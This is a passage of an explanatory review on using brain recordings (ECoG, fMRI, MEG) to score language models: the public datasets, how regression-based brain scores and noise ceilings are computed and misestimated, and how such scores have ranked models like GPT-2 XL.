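# Brain recordings during natural speech as a benchmark for language models: what brain-alignment scores do and do not show

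## What does it mean to test a language model against brain recordings?

A brain score measures how well the activity inside a language model predicts the recorded brain activity of people who hear or read the same words. One such test uses recordings from nine epilepsy patients at New York University. While doctors monitored their epilepsy through electrodes implanted on and in their brains, the patients listened to a 30-minute segment of the podcast *This American Life*, which contains more than 5,000 words. *The “Podcast” ECoG dataset for modeling neural activity during natural language comprehension* (Zada, Nastase and colleagues, 2025) provides the data from all 1,330 electrodes and a transcript that marks when each word starts and stops.

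The same researchers fed the transcript to GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019 that computes a list of 1,600 numbers for every word. Using half of the podcast, they fitted a linear regression to predict from those numbers how strongly the tissue around each electrode would respond to each word. They then used it to predict the responses to the other half and correlated the predictions with the real recordings. They did the same with four simpler descriptions of the podcast: its sound frequencies, its phonemes (the speech sounds that make up a word), its grammar, and a fixed list of numbers for each word that ignores the words around it. Zada and colleagues report that GPT-2 XL gave the best predictions, and at the most electrodes. However, sound frequencies gave better predictions in the early auditory cortex at and just after the start of a word.

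Karamolegkou, Abdou and Søgaard (2023), in *Mapping Brains with Language Models*, trace this kind of work to a 2008 experiment that predicted brain scans for 60 nouns from statistics about which words tend to occur together. They surveyed more than 30 studies on ten datasets and found the evidence for a structural similarity between models and brains still ambiguous. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, treat the match as well established and the reason for it as an open question. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, traced part of the apparent match in three widely used datasets to weak methods and overlooked confounds.

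### What the model contributes

A language model estimates which token, a word or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. Training on very large amounts of text improves these predictions by adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that govern its calculations. GPT-2 XL, for example, has about 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. Each token enters the first layer as a list of numbers. Each layer revises the list using the earlier tokens and passes it on, and the model makes its prediction from the last layer's list. The numbers at any given layer are the model's activations for that token. Researchers calculate a brain score from these activations, not from text the model generates.

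A language model's activations for a word depend on context. Older word vectors, such as GloVe, give a word the same 300 numbers in every context, so "bank" looks identical in a story about fishing and a story about robbery. GPT-2 XL's activations for "bank" would differ between the two stories because they depend on the preceding text. They never depend on later words, which puts the model roughly in the position of a listener. The experimenter chooses how much preceding text to supply and which layer to use. Cheng and colleagues gave each word at least 256 tokens of preceding text, and the layer is often one near the middle. Reporting only a model's brain score therefore leaves out several choices.

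Computing the score also requires access to the model's activations, which a company that sells its model through a chat window does not normally share. Outside researchers therefore work mostly with models that anyone can download. The text models in the 2026 experiments by Cheng and colleagues come from two such families, OPT and Pythia. The largest has 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so results about "language models" may not hold for larger ones.

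### What the recordings measure

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which changes when nearby neurons change their activity. It can locate these changes to within millimetres but takes only about one sample every one or two seconds (Nastase, Liu and colleagues, 2021, *The “Narratives” fMRI dataset for evaluating models of naturalistic language comprehension*). Blood oxygen also responds with a delay, so for one story-listening dataset, Hadidi and colleagues matched each scan to words that ended about four seconds earlier.

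LeBel, Wagner and colleagues (2023) note in *A natural language fMRI dataset for voxelwise encoding models* that a storyteller says roughly six words in the two seconds between scans. Each scan blends the responses to many words, and the analysis has to separate them. But fMRI can cover the whole cortex of a healthy volunteer without surgery. The scan divides the brain into voxels, small blocks that in this dataset measure 2.6 millimetres on each side, and researchers fit a separate regression for every voxel in every person.

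The podcast recordings were made with electrocorticography (ECoG), which measures voltage directly through electrodes on or in the brain. The standard contacts in the podcast study were about two millimetres across and 5 or 10 millimetres apart on a grid. The amplifiers took at least 512 readings a second, so a word that lasts a third of a second spans at least 170 readings. For their test, Zada and colleagues kept only the voltage fluctuations between 70 and 200 cycles per second, the high-gamma band, and tracked how strong these were from moment to moment. Neuroscientists treat high-gamma power as a sign of how active the neurons near an electrode are. The researchers say they chose it for simplicity, and that slower rhythms may also carry information about language.

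These electrodes record with precise timing, but their coverage of the brain is patchy. Clinicians choose where to place them based on the patient's seizures, without regard for research. Patients in the podcast study had between 75 and 264 electrodes each; one had them only in the right hemisphere, and several had them only in the left. An average over electrodes therefore reflects the areas that doctors needed to monitor in people with epilepsy.

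Magnetoencephalography (MEG) uses sensors outside the head to measure the magnetic fields produced by the brain's electrical activity. It gives fine timing without surgery, but the signal is very noisy. In *Introducing MEG-MASC a high-quality magneto-encephalography dataset for evaluating natural speech processing*, Gwilliams, Flick and colleagues (2023) tried to predict simple properties of words and speech sounds from single moments of MEG recording. They describe a correlation of 0.08 between predicted and actual values as typical for such data. A low score can reflect noise in the recording as much as the quality of the model, so many researchers divide their scores by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the best result any model could reach on data of that quality.

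Studies also differ in which parts of the brain they score. Many use only the language network, a set of connected frontal and temporal regions, mostly on the left, that respond more to sentences than to matched non-language material. Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) note in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* that these regions support both understanding and producing language, whether spoken, written or signed, and that damage to them causes linguistic deficits. The regions' borders differ from person to person, so researchers usually locate them with a short separate scan. Other groups, including LeBel's, fit every voxel in the cortex.

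### The public story-listening datasets

Recording brains is expensive, and most papers on brain scores reuse a few public collections. These differ mainly in how they divide scanner time between people. In LeBel and colleagues' collection, eight people each heard about six hours of autobiographical stories from *The Moth*, a storytelling podcast, and three of them continued to nearly sixteen hours. Nastase and colleagues pooled seven years of experiments at Princeton into the Narratives collection, which has 345 participants but far less material from each. Each story has between 16 and 82 listeners. For brain scores, more data per person is usually more useful than more people, because a regression with hundreds or thousands of inputs per word needs a lot of data from the same brain.

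A model that works from text has no access to a speaker's voice, but it can still be compared with listeners because much of what the brain does with a story apparently doesn't depend on whether the person hears or reads it. The best evidence for this comes from Deniz, Nunez-Elizalde and colleagues (2019), in *The Representation of Semantic Information Across Human Cerebral Cortex*. Nine people heard and read the same *Moth* stories in an fMRI scanner. In most of the cortex that responds to meaning, voxels responded to very similar kinds of meaning in both conditions, and a regression fitted on either condition could predict responses in the other.

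*Brain Treebank* (Wang, Yaari and colleagues, 2024) is the largest of the electrode collections. It contains recordings from ten epilepsy patients, aged 4 to 19, who watched Hollywood films at Boston Children's Hospital. The recordings cover 43 hours and 223,000 words. Films also contain pictures and music, and much of the brain's response to them is unrelated to words. After the researchers controlled for the visual and sound features they had measured, about 16% of electrodes still responded to words. Most of the patients were children or teenagers, whereas the other collections here come from adults.

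The MEG-MASC collection by Gwilliams and colleagues has about two hours of recordings per person, but most participants heard the same hour twice, which helps reduce noise but adds no new words. Three synthetic voices read the stories, interrupting them about every half minute with a list of random words so that researchers can compare the same kinds of words inside and outside a story.

| Dataset | Method | People | Material per person |
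|---|---|---|---|
| Podcast, Zada and colleagues | ECoG | 9 | 30 minutes of one podcast |
| LeBel and colleagues | fMRI | 8 | 370 minutes of stories; 949 minutes for three people |
| Deniz and colleagues | fMRI | 9 | 10 stories of 10–15 minutes and a test story, each heard and read |
| Narratives, Nastase and colleagues | fMRI | 345 | One or more of 27 stories, 3–56 minutes each |
| Brain Treebank, Wang and colleagues | Depth electrodes | 10 | 4.3 hours of film on average |
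| MEG-MASC, Gwilliams and colleagues | MEG | 27 | 4 stories, about an hour, usually heard twice |

### Reading and isolated sentences

Several of the best-known results in the field come from experiments that did not use spoken stories. In Pereira2018 (datasets are named by first author and year), ten people in an fMRI scanner read short passages on topics such as professions and musical instruments. Each sentence stayed on the screen for four seconds, with a four-second gap before the next. Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues (2024) report in *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* that participants read everything three times and that the dataset contains the average of the three responses to each sentence.

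In Fedorenko2016, an ECoG dataset, five patients read 52 unconnected eight-word sentences, one word at a time. The total is 416 words, less than a tenth of the podcast. In Tuckute2024, five people read 1,000 separate six-word sentences during fMRI, and the researchers reduced the response of the whole left-hemisphere language network to a single value per sentence.

These designs let the experimenter choose every sentence, and the gaps keep neighbouring responses apart. A thousand unrelated sentences can also cover more kinds of language than a few stories. But these designs take away context. A reader of a six-word sentence has at most five earlier words to go on, and so does the model, while a listener to a *Moth* story may need something the speaker mentioned ten minutes ago. LeBel and colleagues warn that findings from isolated words and sentences may not generalise to natural language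 for this reason. Word-by-word presentation is also an unusual way to read, and Deniz and colleagues, who used it themselves, point out that the reader cannot choose which word to look at.

Continuous speech is hard to analyze because loudness, speaking rate, grammar and topic all change together, and adjacent moments resemble each other in the sound, in the text and in the brain. Gwilliams and colleagues argue that researchers can deal with this by modeling the competing explanations alongside the one they are testing. This helps with the explanations they include, but any they overlook can still contribute to the score. The speech is also natural only to a degree. The *Moth* stories are monologues about personal experience, and participants don't hold a conversation in any of these collections.

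Findings from one type of dataset may therefore not hold for the other. Hadidi and colleagues limit their critical conclusions to Pereira2018, Fedorenko2016 and Blank2014, a small listening dataset whose stories contain deliberately rare and complex grammar. Favourable results from these datasets should be limited in the same way.

### What people might want a score to show

Brain alignment is the match between a model's activations and people's brain responses, which a brain score is meant to measure. "Alignment" has a different meaning in AI safety, where an aligned system does what people intend or, more broadly, acts in keeping with human values. A model with high brain alignment could still lie to its users. When Tuckute and colleagues refer to GPT-2 XL as "the most brain-aligned language model", they mean that it had matched brain responses best in an earlier comparison of models.

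Someone might cite a high brain score as evidence that a model gets from words to meaning by steps like the brain's. That follows only if the match comes from shared computation rather than from something simpler that both track, such as how fast the speaker is talking. Someone might instead claim that models with higher scores are better at language or more capable in general. This claim is easier to check, because the scores can be compared with results on ordinary tests of ability. Karamolegkou and colleagues base their cautious optimism on correlations between brain scores and the size and quality of models.

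The most ambitious claim would be that a model with a high score is more likely to be honest, follow instructions or avoid harm. The data are far from showing this. The participants only listened to stories or read sentences, so the recordings contain nothing about what they would do or approve of. The model also did nothing that could be judged as good or bad behaviour.

Evaluators have reason to want brain recordings to work as a test. Most tests of language models use either questions with known answers or replies that people rate. Test questions can leak into training data, and a model can learn to produce the sort of reply that raters like. When a model is compared with electrode recordings of a person listening to a podcast, there are no replies to rate, so the model can't gain by pleasing raters. The comparison also covers the model's processing between input and output, which can't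 be assessed by marking answers right or wrong.

Nastase and colleagues intended Narratives as a benchmark, citing the shared image collections that helped speed up computer vision research. A public platform, Brain-Score, already ranks models by how well they match brain data. But anyone can download the podcast, Narratives and LeBel recordings for free from OpenNeuro, a public archive, and a developer could train a model on them to raise its score. Cheng and colleagues have already trained models directly on brain responses so that they predict the brain better.

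## How is a brain score calculated?

Analysts make choices at almost every step in calculating a brain score, so two groups can get different scores for the same model from the same recording.

### Collecting the activations

The analyst runs the transcript through the model and saves the activations for every word. Models split some words into several tokens, so the analyst either averages the activations of a word's tokens or keeps only those of the last one. For GPT-2 XL and the podcast, this produces a table with more than 5,000 rows, one per word, and 1,600 columns.

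Each of the model's 48 layers gives a different table. Zada and colleagues used the middle layer. Other researchers score every layer and report the best result, which favours models with many layers because each extra layer is another chance at a high score. Using separate data to choose the layer can avoid this.

Larger models also tend to have more columns per layer, which gives the regression more predictors. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) argue that this artificially raises the scores of larger models. They used 128 units (single columns of activations) from every model they tested. They chose the units with the same contrast between sentences and non-language material that neuroscientists use to locate the language network. Using 1,024 or 4,096 units instead increased the scores slightly but left the ranking of the models mostly unchanged.

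The analyst also decides how much preceding text the model gets. For the stories in Blank2014, AlKhamissi and colleagues gave the model the words heard during the last 32 scans, about a minute of speech. A listener near the end of a five-minute story has heard much more, but giving a model more context doesn't always improve the match. Karamolegkou and colleagues describe a 2019 comparison, using recordings of people reading a *Harry Potter* chapter, in which the match weakened as models took in more distant text.

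### Matching words to the recording

The ECoG signal changes much faster than the words do. Zada and colleagues took the four seconds of signal around the start of each word and fitted a separate regression for each electrode at each time lag. The regression for a lag of 200 milliseconds, for example, uses the activations for a word to predict how active the tissue was 200 milliseconds after the word began. This gives each electrode a curve of scores over time. Because words differ in length, Zada and colleagues suggest that lining up the signal with the middle of each word might be a good compromise. They also suggest modelling the signal continuously instead of in windows. *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance* (2026) reduces the same podcast recordings to four values a second, for speech that runs at nearly three words a second.

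fMRI has the opposite problem, because several words fall within one scan. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, used Lanczos interpolation, which computes one row of activations per scan as a weighted sum over the words around it. Hadidi and colleagues simply assigned each word in Blank2014 to the two-second scan in which it ended. Analysts also clean the scans before using them. Antonello and Huth subtracted slow drifts from each voxel's signal, discarded 20 seconds at each end of every scan, and rescaled all voxels to the same variance.

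The analyst then has to allow for the slow blood-oxygen response. One option is a fixed shift, such as the four seconds Hadidi and colleagues use. The other is to place copies of the activations from several earlier scans side by side, so that the regression learns a separate weight for each delay. This lets the timing of the response differ from voxel to voxel (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025, *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*). It also widens the table. With four delays, GPT-2 XL's 1,600 columns become 6,400.

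### Fitting the regression

The regression predicts a voxel's response at each scan as a weighted sum of the activations in that scan's row:

ŷ = Xw

X is the table of activations, with one row per scan and one column for each combination of activation and delay. w is the list of weights, one per column, and ŷ is the list of predicted responses. Ordinary regression chooses the weights that minimize the sum of the squared errors. This fails when the table has more columns than rows. Blank2014 has 1,317 scans, so with 6,400 columns, infinitely many sets of weights would fit the recording perfectly, including its noise, and most would predict new scans badly.

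Researchers therefore usually use ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights. It chooses the w that minimises

‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

where y is the list of recorded responses. The first term is the sum of the squared errors over all scans. The second is the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a number λ that the analyst sets. If λ is zero, this is ordinary regression, and as λ grows, the weights shrink towards zero. The solution is

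w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. (This assumes that the analyst has first subtracted the mean from every column and from the responses.)

To choose λ, the analyst fits the regression on part of the training data with several values of λ, tests each on the remaining training data, and keeps the best. A typical fMRI dataset has around 100,000 voxels, and the analyst may choose a separate λ for each. Researchers who combine a model's activations with other descriptions of the speech, such as its sound frequencies, can also give each group of columns its own penalty. Dupré la Tour and colleagues recommend this method, called banded ridge regression, because it helps separate overlapping descriptions.

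Most researchers use linear regression because a more powerful method could compute features from the activations that the model itself never computed. But even a linear regression can ignore most of a model's activations and combine the rest differently for every voxel. A good prediction therefore shows that the activations contain useful information in an accessible form, but not that any part of the model behaves like the voxel being predicted.

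### Testing the predictions

The analyst next applies the fitted weights to text that played no part in the fitting and compares the predictions with the recorded responses. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation:

r = cov(ŷ, y) / (sd(ŷ) × sd(y))

The numerator is the covariance, which is positive when predictions and responses tend to rise and fall together. Dividing by the two standard deviations scales it to between −1 and 1. The correlation doesn't depend on the size of the predictions, so a model that predicts every rise and fall at half its true height still scores 1. Some researchers use the coefficient of determination, R², which penalises such errors.

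The score depends heavily on the choice of test data. Zada and colleagues tested on each half of the podcast in turn, training on the other half, and averaged the two correlations. AlKhamissi and colleagues held out whole stories or topics where they could, because a random split can put neighbouring, nearly identical moments in both training and test data and inflate the score.

Other measures can make weak predictions look better. In pairwise matching, the analyst takes two predictions and two real responses and checks whether the correct pairing is a closer match than the swapped one. Guessing would succeed half the time. A prediction can pass even if it is far from the real response, as long as it is further from the wrong one. Karamolegkou and colleagues found eight measures in the studies they surveyed and judged pairwise matching less conservative than others. They cite a 2019 reanalysis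 by Minnema and Herbelot, who predicted words from brain scans rather than the reverse and got positive results only with pairwise matching.

### The noise ceiling

A correlation of 0.20 could be a poor result or an excellent one, depending on how noisy the recording is. If someone hears the same story twice, the two recordings will differ because of scanner noise and brain activity unrelated to the story. The model makes the same prediction both times, so it cannot match the part of the recording that changes.

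The tutorial *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient* (2026) shows that the best possible prediction is the signal, the average response over an endless number of repeats. The noise ceiling is the signal's correlation with the real recording:

ceiling = √(variance of the signal / total variance)

The fraction under the square root is the recording's reliability. Nobody can observe the signal directly, but researchers can estimate the reliability if participants heard or read the same material several times. They split the repeats at random into two halves, average the responses within each half and correlate the two averages. This correlation, r_half, is too low for the full data because each half contains only half the repeats. A formula that the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown published in 1910 for scores on mental tests corrects for this:

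reliability = 2 × r_half / (1 + r_half)

The ceiling is the square root of the result, because noise in each half lowers the correlation between them, while a perfect model's predictions contain no noise. If perfect predictions would correlate with a recording at 0.63, two equally noisy recordings would correlate with each other at only 0.63 × 0.63, or about 0.40.

Suppose the two halves correlate at 0.25. The corrected reliability is 0.50 / 1.25 = 0.40, and the ceiling is √0.40, or about 0.63. A model with a raw score of 0.20 reaches 0.20 / 0.63, or 32%, of that ceiling. Omitting the square root would give 0.20 / 0.40, or 50%.

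*How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* (Van Bree, Styrnal and Hebart, 2025) warns against treating reliability as a correlation. Reliability is the share of the variance that a perfect model could explain, so the highest correlation a model could reach is the square root of reliability. The paper's systematic literature review suggests that the mistaken reading is more common than the correct one. Because reliability is lower than its square root, except at 0 and 1, the mistake makes models look closer to the ceiling than they are.

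The same result also looks larger as a correlation than as a share of variance. The model in the example reaches 32% of the maximum correlation, but it explains only 4% (0.20²) of the total variance, a tenth of the 40% that a perfect model could explain. *TRIBE* (2025), which presents a model that predicts fMRI responses to films, reports a normalised correlation of 0.54 and describes it as 54% of the explainable variance, but squaring 0.54 gives about 29%. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (Rahimi, Yaghoobzadeh and Daliri, 2025) avoids this problem by dividing explained variance by the square of the ceiling.

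A ceiling also applies only to the number of repeats that were averaged. If each half in the example were a single hearing, the ceiling for predicting one hearing would be √0.25 = 0.50, lower than the 0.63 for the average of both. Averaging four hearings would raise the ceiling to about 0.76. The estimate is unreliable when the halves barely correlate, and the formula fails when the correlation is negative. The tutorial mentions a laboratory studying neurons in the visual system that regularly used the method with hundreds of images and about 50 repeats of each. Language datasets seldom have nearly as many repeats. Pereira2018 has only three, and many story datasets have none.

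### What happens when the ceiling is too low

When no participant heard the same story more than once, researchers often estimate the noise ceiling by comparing different people who heard the same story. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues worked out mathematically when five common methods give inaccurate estimates (*Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, 2026). They checked the results on simulated recordings, where they knew the true ceiling, and compared them with three real datasets.

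| Method | How it works | Repeats in one person under identical conditions | Recordings from different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-half correlation | Correlate the averages of two halves, then apply the Spearman–Brown correction and the square root | Accurate for long recordings if all repeats are equally noisy | Too low, but less so as the number of people grows |
| Across-trial variance | Estimate the noise from differences between recordings and subtract it from the total variance | Accurate for long recordings | Too low, but less so as the number of people grows |
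| Leave-one-out correlation | Correlate each recording with the average of the others | Too low, but approaches the true ceiling with more repeats | Too low, however many people take part |
| Trial-to-mean correlation | Correlate each recording with an average that includes it | Usually too high, but approaches the true ceiling with more repeats | Too low once enough people take part |
| Leave-one-out prediction | Use a regression to predict one person's recording from everyone else's | Seldom used | Too low in practice |

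Methods that estimate the ceiling by comparing different people go wrong because they treat individual differences as noise. Suppose a voxel in one listener responds mainly to people's names, and the matching voxel in another listener responds mainly to place names. Each might respond the same way every time, and a language model could predict both, because each voxel has its own regression weights. But the two voxels would correlate only weakly, so the estimated ceiling would be low.

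Leave-one-out prediction should handle such differences better, because the regression can draw on any voxel in the other listeners' brains. It is also the most popular method for language. Of the 16 language papers that Maier and colleagues list by method, ten use it. But every extra listener adds thousands of columns to the regression while the story stays the same length, so the regression increasingly fits noise. Researchers usually repeat the calculation with larger and larger groups and extend the resulting curve to an infinite number of people, using the formula

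ceiling × (1 − e^(−n/τ))

where n is the number of people in the group and τ is a fitted constant that sets how quickly the curve levels off. Maier and colleagues found that this curve levels off too soon and leaves out the errors from overfitting, both of which make the estimate too low. They suggest that this may be why researchers often report scores above the supposed maximum.

AlKhamissi and colleagues estimated ceilings of only 0.086 and 0.144 for the two experiments in Pereira2018. They used leave-one-out prediction for both and extended the curve only for the second. They then tested SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, at 16 points in its training. Its normalised score on Pereira2018 was above 1 at ten of those points and reached 1.14, so the ceiling was too low unless this was chance.

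A score just below 1 can be more misleading, because it looks plausible. With an estimated ceiling of 0.144, a raw score of 0.14 is 97% of the maximum. If the true ceiling were 0.30, the same score would be 47%. A claim that a model predicts almost everything predictable in a recording therefore depends on the ceiling estimate as well as the model.

Ceilings can also be too high. If two recordings contain the same scanner drift, the methods count the drift as signal. When recordings are short and responses are weak, replacing negative estimates with zero raises the average. If listeners' hearts speed up at the same tense moment in a story, the effect on the scan also counts as signal, because it recurs whenever someone hears the story and a model could in principle predict it. The ceiling is therefore a limit on how well a model could predict the whole recording, including effects that don't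 come from language processing.

The real recordings in this study came from people looking at images or watching an episode of the television series *Sherlock*, so the size of the error for spoken stories is still unknown. The mathematics doesn't depend on what people saw or heard, but it assumes that the noise is independent from one recording to the next and fades quickly over time. When researchers know only a minimum value for the ceiling, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting a range from the raw score to the normalised score, with the normalised score capped at 1. In the Pereira2018 example, the range would run from 0.14 to 0.97, which is too wide to tell whether the model is close to perfect.

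### Averaging the results

To get a single score, the analyst usually divides each voxel's correlation by its own ceiling and averages over all voxels:

score = (1/m) × Σ (rᵢ / cᵢ)

Here m is the number of voxels, rᵢ is the correlation for voxel i, and cᵢ is its ceiling. Dividing by the ceiling gives noisy voxels a lot of influence. A chance correlation of 0.05 adds 0.50 to the sum if the ceiling is 0.10, but only 0.08 if the ceiling is 0.60. The choice of which voxels to include can therefore also change the result. With ECoG, the analyst also has to combine the time lags. Zada and colleagues' brain maps show each electrode's highest correlation at any lag, which tends to be higher than the correlation at that same lag in new data.

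Many researchers then average over people and datasets, which can hide large differences. AlKhamissi and colleagues reported an average of 0.54 for the last version of SmolLM2-360M they tested. Its scores on the individual datasets were 1.05 on Pereira2018, 0.82 on Fedorenko2016, 0.63 on Tuckute2024, 0.13 on Blank2014 and 0.05 on Narratives. The two lowest scores are for the only datasets in which people listened to stories, so the model did well on written sentences but predicted almost nothing about natural speech.

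Because of these choices, Karamolegkou and colleagues warn against directly comparing scores from different studies, even studies that use the same measure. Comparing two models is much safer when one group has tested both in the same way on the same recordings.

### Measures that don't use a regression

Some researchers use representational similarity analysis (RSA), which doesn't involve predicting brain responses. They calculate how different the brain's responses to each pair of sentences are, do the same for the model's activations, and correlate the two sets of differences. One experiment in Pereira2018 has 384 sentences, which form 73,536 pairs. The score is high if sentences that produce similar brain activity also produce similar activations in the model.

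Centered kernel alignment (CKA) also compares patterns of similarity across sentences. Its most common form is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where X contains the model's activations and Y the brain responses, with one row per sentence in each and the mean subtracted from every column. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries in a table. The result ranges from 0 to 1.

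RSA and CKA need no training data and have no λ or delays to fit. They are also stricter in that they take the activations as they are, whereas a regression can ignore the ones that don't help. Maier and colleagues also point out that an RSA comparison makes a single prediction for everyone, so individual differences don't distort its ceiling in the way described above. But a regression that has only memorised its training data will fail on held-out sentences, while RSA and CKA, in their basic form, don't test predictions on new material.

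AlKhamissi and colleagues tested all three measures with eight models from the Pythia family. They gave each trained model the sentences and stories that participants had read or heard, and also random token sequences of the same length. A sound measure should give much lower scores for the random sequences, because they are unrelated to what the participants read or heard. CKA gave about the same score for both. It also gave higher scores to untrained models, which have random weights, than to trained ones. RSA distinguished real text from random tokens better than CKA did, and linear regression did this best.

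CKA may have failed because the random sequences kept the length of the originals, and length can affect both brain responses and activations. Whatever the cause, a high CKA score on these datasets is not evidence that a model has processed the text. AlKhamissi and colleagues therefore used linear regression for the rest of their study. The untrained models still scored about half as high as the trained ones with linear regression.

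## How have brain scores been used to rank models?

Early researchers used language models mainly to study the brain and tested only a few at a time. In 2014, Leila Wehbe and colleagues compared brain recordings of people reading with language models that took context into account. In 2016, Alexander Huth and colleagues used fixed word vectors to map where the cortex responds to different kinds of meaning in spoken stories. In 2018, Shailee Jain and Huth replaced the fixed vectors with activations from a recurrent network, which processes one word at a time and keeps a running summary of the text so far. In 2019, Mariya Toneva and Wehbe extended the approach to transformers, the type of network used in GPT-2. Each layer of a transformer can draw directly on any other word in the available text instead of relying on a summary.

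These groups used different models, recordings and methods, so their results could not show which model matched the brain best. In *The neural architecture of language* (2021), Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues tested 43 models on the same recordings. They took this approach from vision research, where comparisons of many networks had shown that those better at recognising objects also predicted brain responses better.

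### The 2021 comparison

The 43 models included word vectors such as GloVe, recurrent networks and many transformers. Some of the transformers, like GPT-2, predict the next word from the words before it. Others, such as BERT, learn to fill in missing words using the words on both sides.

Schrimpf and colleagues scored every layer of every model on three sets of recordings from the brain's language network. They fitted a linear regression on 80% of the material and tested it on the other 20%, doing this five times with a different fifth held out each time. They took the median correlation across each person's voxels, electrodes or regions, then the median across people, and divided the result by an estimated noise ceiling. Each model's score is that of its best layer. They also tested how well each model's last layer predicted the time people spent on each word when reading stories at their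 own pace, using the Futrell2018 data from 179 readers.

GPT-2 XL had the best scores overall:

| Dataset | Task | Ceiling | GPT-2 XL's score | Implied raw correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 | Reading passages, one sentence at a time | 0.32 | Close to 100% | About 0.32 |
| Fedorenko2016 | Reading sentences, one word at a time | 0.17 | Close to 100% | About 0.17 |
| Blank2014 | Listening to five-minute stories | 0.20 | 32% | About 0.06 |
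| Futrell2018 | Reading stories at one's own pace | 0.76 | Close to 100% | About 0.76 |

Schrimpf and colleagues' 2021 paper is best known for claiming that the best models predict nearly 100% of the explainable variance in responses to sentences. They wrote that earlier models had reached 30 to 50% at most. But they estimated the ceilings on explainable variance by leave-one-out prediction, which tends to set them too low. The estimates also vary with the procedure, and AlKhamissi and colleagues' ceilings for Pereira2018 were less than half the 2021 figure.

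The claim also applies only to reading. In Blank2014, the one dataset with spoken stories, GPT-2 XL reached 32% of the maximum correlation, which is about 10% of the explainable variance (0.32²). Schrimpf and colleagues suggest that stories may require longer-range context than these models handle well.

Transformers scored higher than recurrent networks and word vectors, and larger models scored higher than smaller ones. GPT-2 scored higher than BERT and its relatives. Schrimpf and colleagues consider GPT-2 the more plausible model of a reader or listener because it doesn't use upcoming words. However, they compared existing models that also differed in size and training data, so the result can't show that this difference caused GPT-2's higher score.

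### Does predicting words better raise the score?

Schrimpf and colleagues also compared brain scores with the models' ability to predict the next word in Wikipedia articles. The usual measure of this is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

N is the number of words in the test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the actual word at position i. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words, so a lower perplexity is better.

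Models that predicted the next word better tended to have higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44 averaged across the datasets. The relationship was significant for Pereira2018 and Blank2014 but not for Fedorenko2016. Brain scores had no such relationship with results on GLUE, a set of language tests that includes judging whether a sentence is grammatical and whether one sentence follows from another. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the brain's language system is optimised for prediction. How well models predicted reading times also correlated with their brain scores (0.65) and with their next-word prediction (0.67).

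A correlation of 0.44 leaves about four-fifths of the variation between models unexplained. The 43 models also include several sizes of the same few designs, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. The comparison with GLUE favours word prediction because most of the models had learned to predict words, and none received further training on the GLUE tasks. Schrimpf and colleagues fitted only a linear readout to each model's existing activations, and low GLUE results may partly reflect the limits of that method. They acknowledge that a proper test would require training many models from scratch on many tasks, which they considered too expensive.

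Even with random weights, GPT-2 XL averaged about 51% across the three brain datasets. Training raised scores by 53% on average, but it lowered some models' scores on Fedorenko2016 and Blank2014. Across models, scores before and after training correlated at 0.74. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that a model's architecture contributes a lot to its match with the brain. They ruled out the number of activations as the explanation because random vectors of the same length, one per word, scored below 15% on average. Two of the 2021 findings disappeared in a later reanalysis of the same recordings.

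Caucheteux and King (2022), in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, made models easier to compare by training 36 small transformers on the same Wikipedia text. The models had 4 to 12 layers and learned to predict either the next word or a missing one. Caucheteux and King scored them at 100 stages of training against brain recordings of people reading isolated Dutch sentences of 9 to 15 words. The sample was far larger than in 2021, with fMRI from 100 people and MEG from 95, but the study did not use natural speech.

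Brain scores generally rose as models got better at predicting words, with a correlation of 0.77 for MEG and 0.57 for fMRI. Word-prediction accuracy accounted for more of the differences in score than any other factor, including the amount of training. But among models trained to predict the next word, fMRI scores peaked at 32% accuracy and MEG scores at 43%, and the most accurate models, at 46%, scored significantly lower on both. The overall correlation therefore depends largely on the difference between barely trained models and competent ones.

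Pasquiou, Lakretz and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data*, asked the same question using fMRI recordings of 51 people listening to an audiobook of *The Little Prince*. They trained their own GloVe, GPT-2, BERT and LSTM (a type of recurrent network) models with the same vocabulary and on the same collections of text. The networks had only one, two or four layers. For each test, they held out a complete ten-minute stretch of the audiobook.

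Pasquiou and colleagues found no consistent relationship between perplexity and brain score. The LSTMs had worse perplexity than the GPT-2 models on average but higher brain scores. Adding layers improved both measures within each type of model, but further training could improve perplexity without raising the brain score. They also found that BERT predicted responses better than GPT-2 throughout the language network, which reversed one of the 2021 rankings.

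These results are less contradictory than they look, because the studies compared different models. Caucheteux and King included models that had learned almost nothing, and learning to predict words at all clearly raises brain scores. Pasquiou and colleagues mostly compared models that had already learned a good deal, and Caucheteux and King also found that the relationship between word prediction and brain scores no longer held among such models. Perplexity is therefore a poor way to choose between competent models. The comparison between BERT and GPT-2 is harder to settle. BERT can use words that the listener has not yet heard, which may help it predict slow fMRI signals that mix responses to several words, and results from a four-layer GPT-2 may not generalize well to the 48-layer GPT-2 XL.

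### What electrodes add

fMRI is too slow to show whether the brain anticipates a word. Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022), in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, used the podcast ECoG recordings from New York University. They compared ways of representing a word instead of ranking many models.

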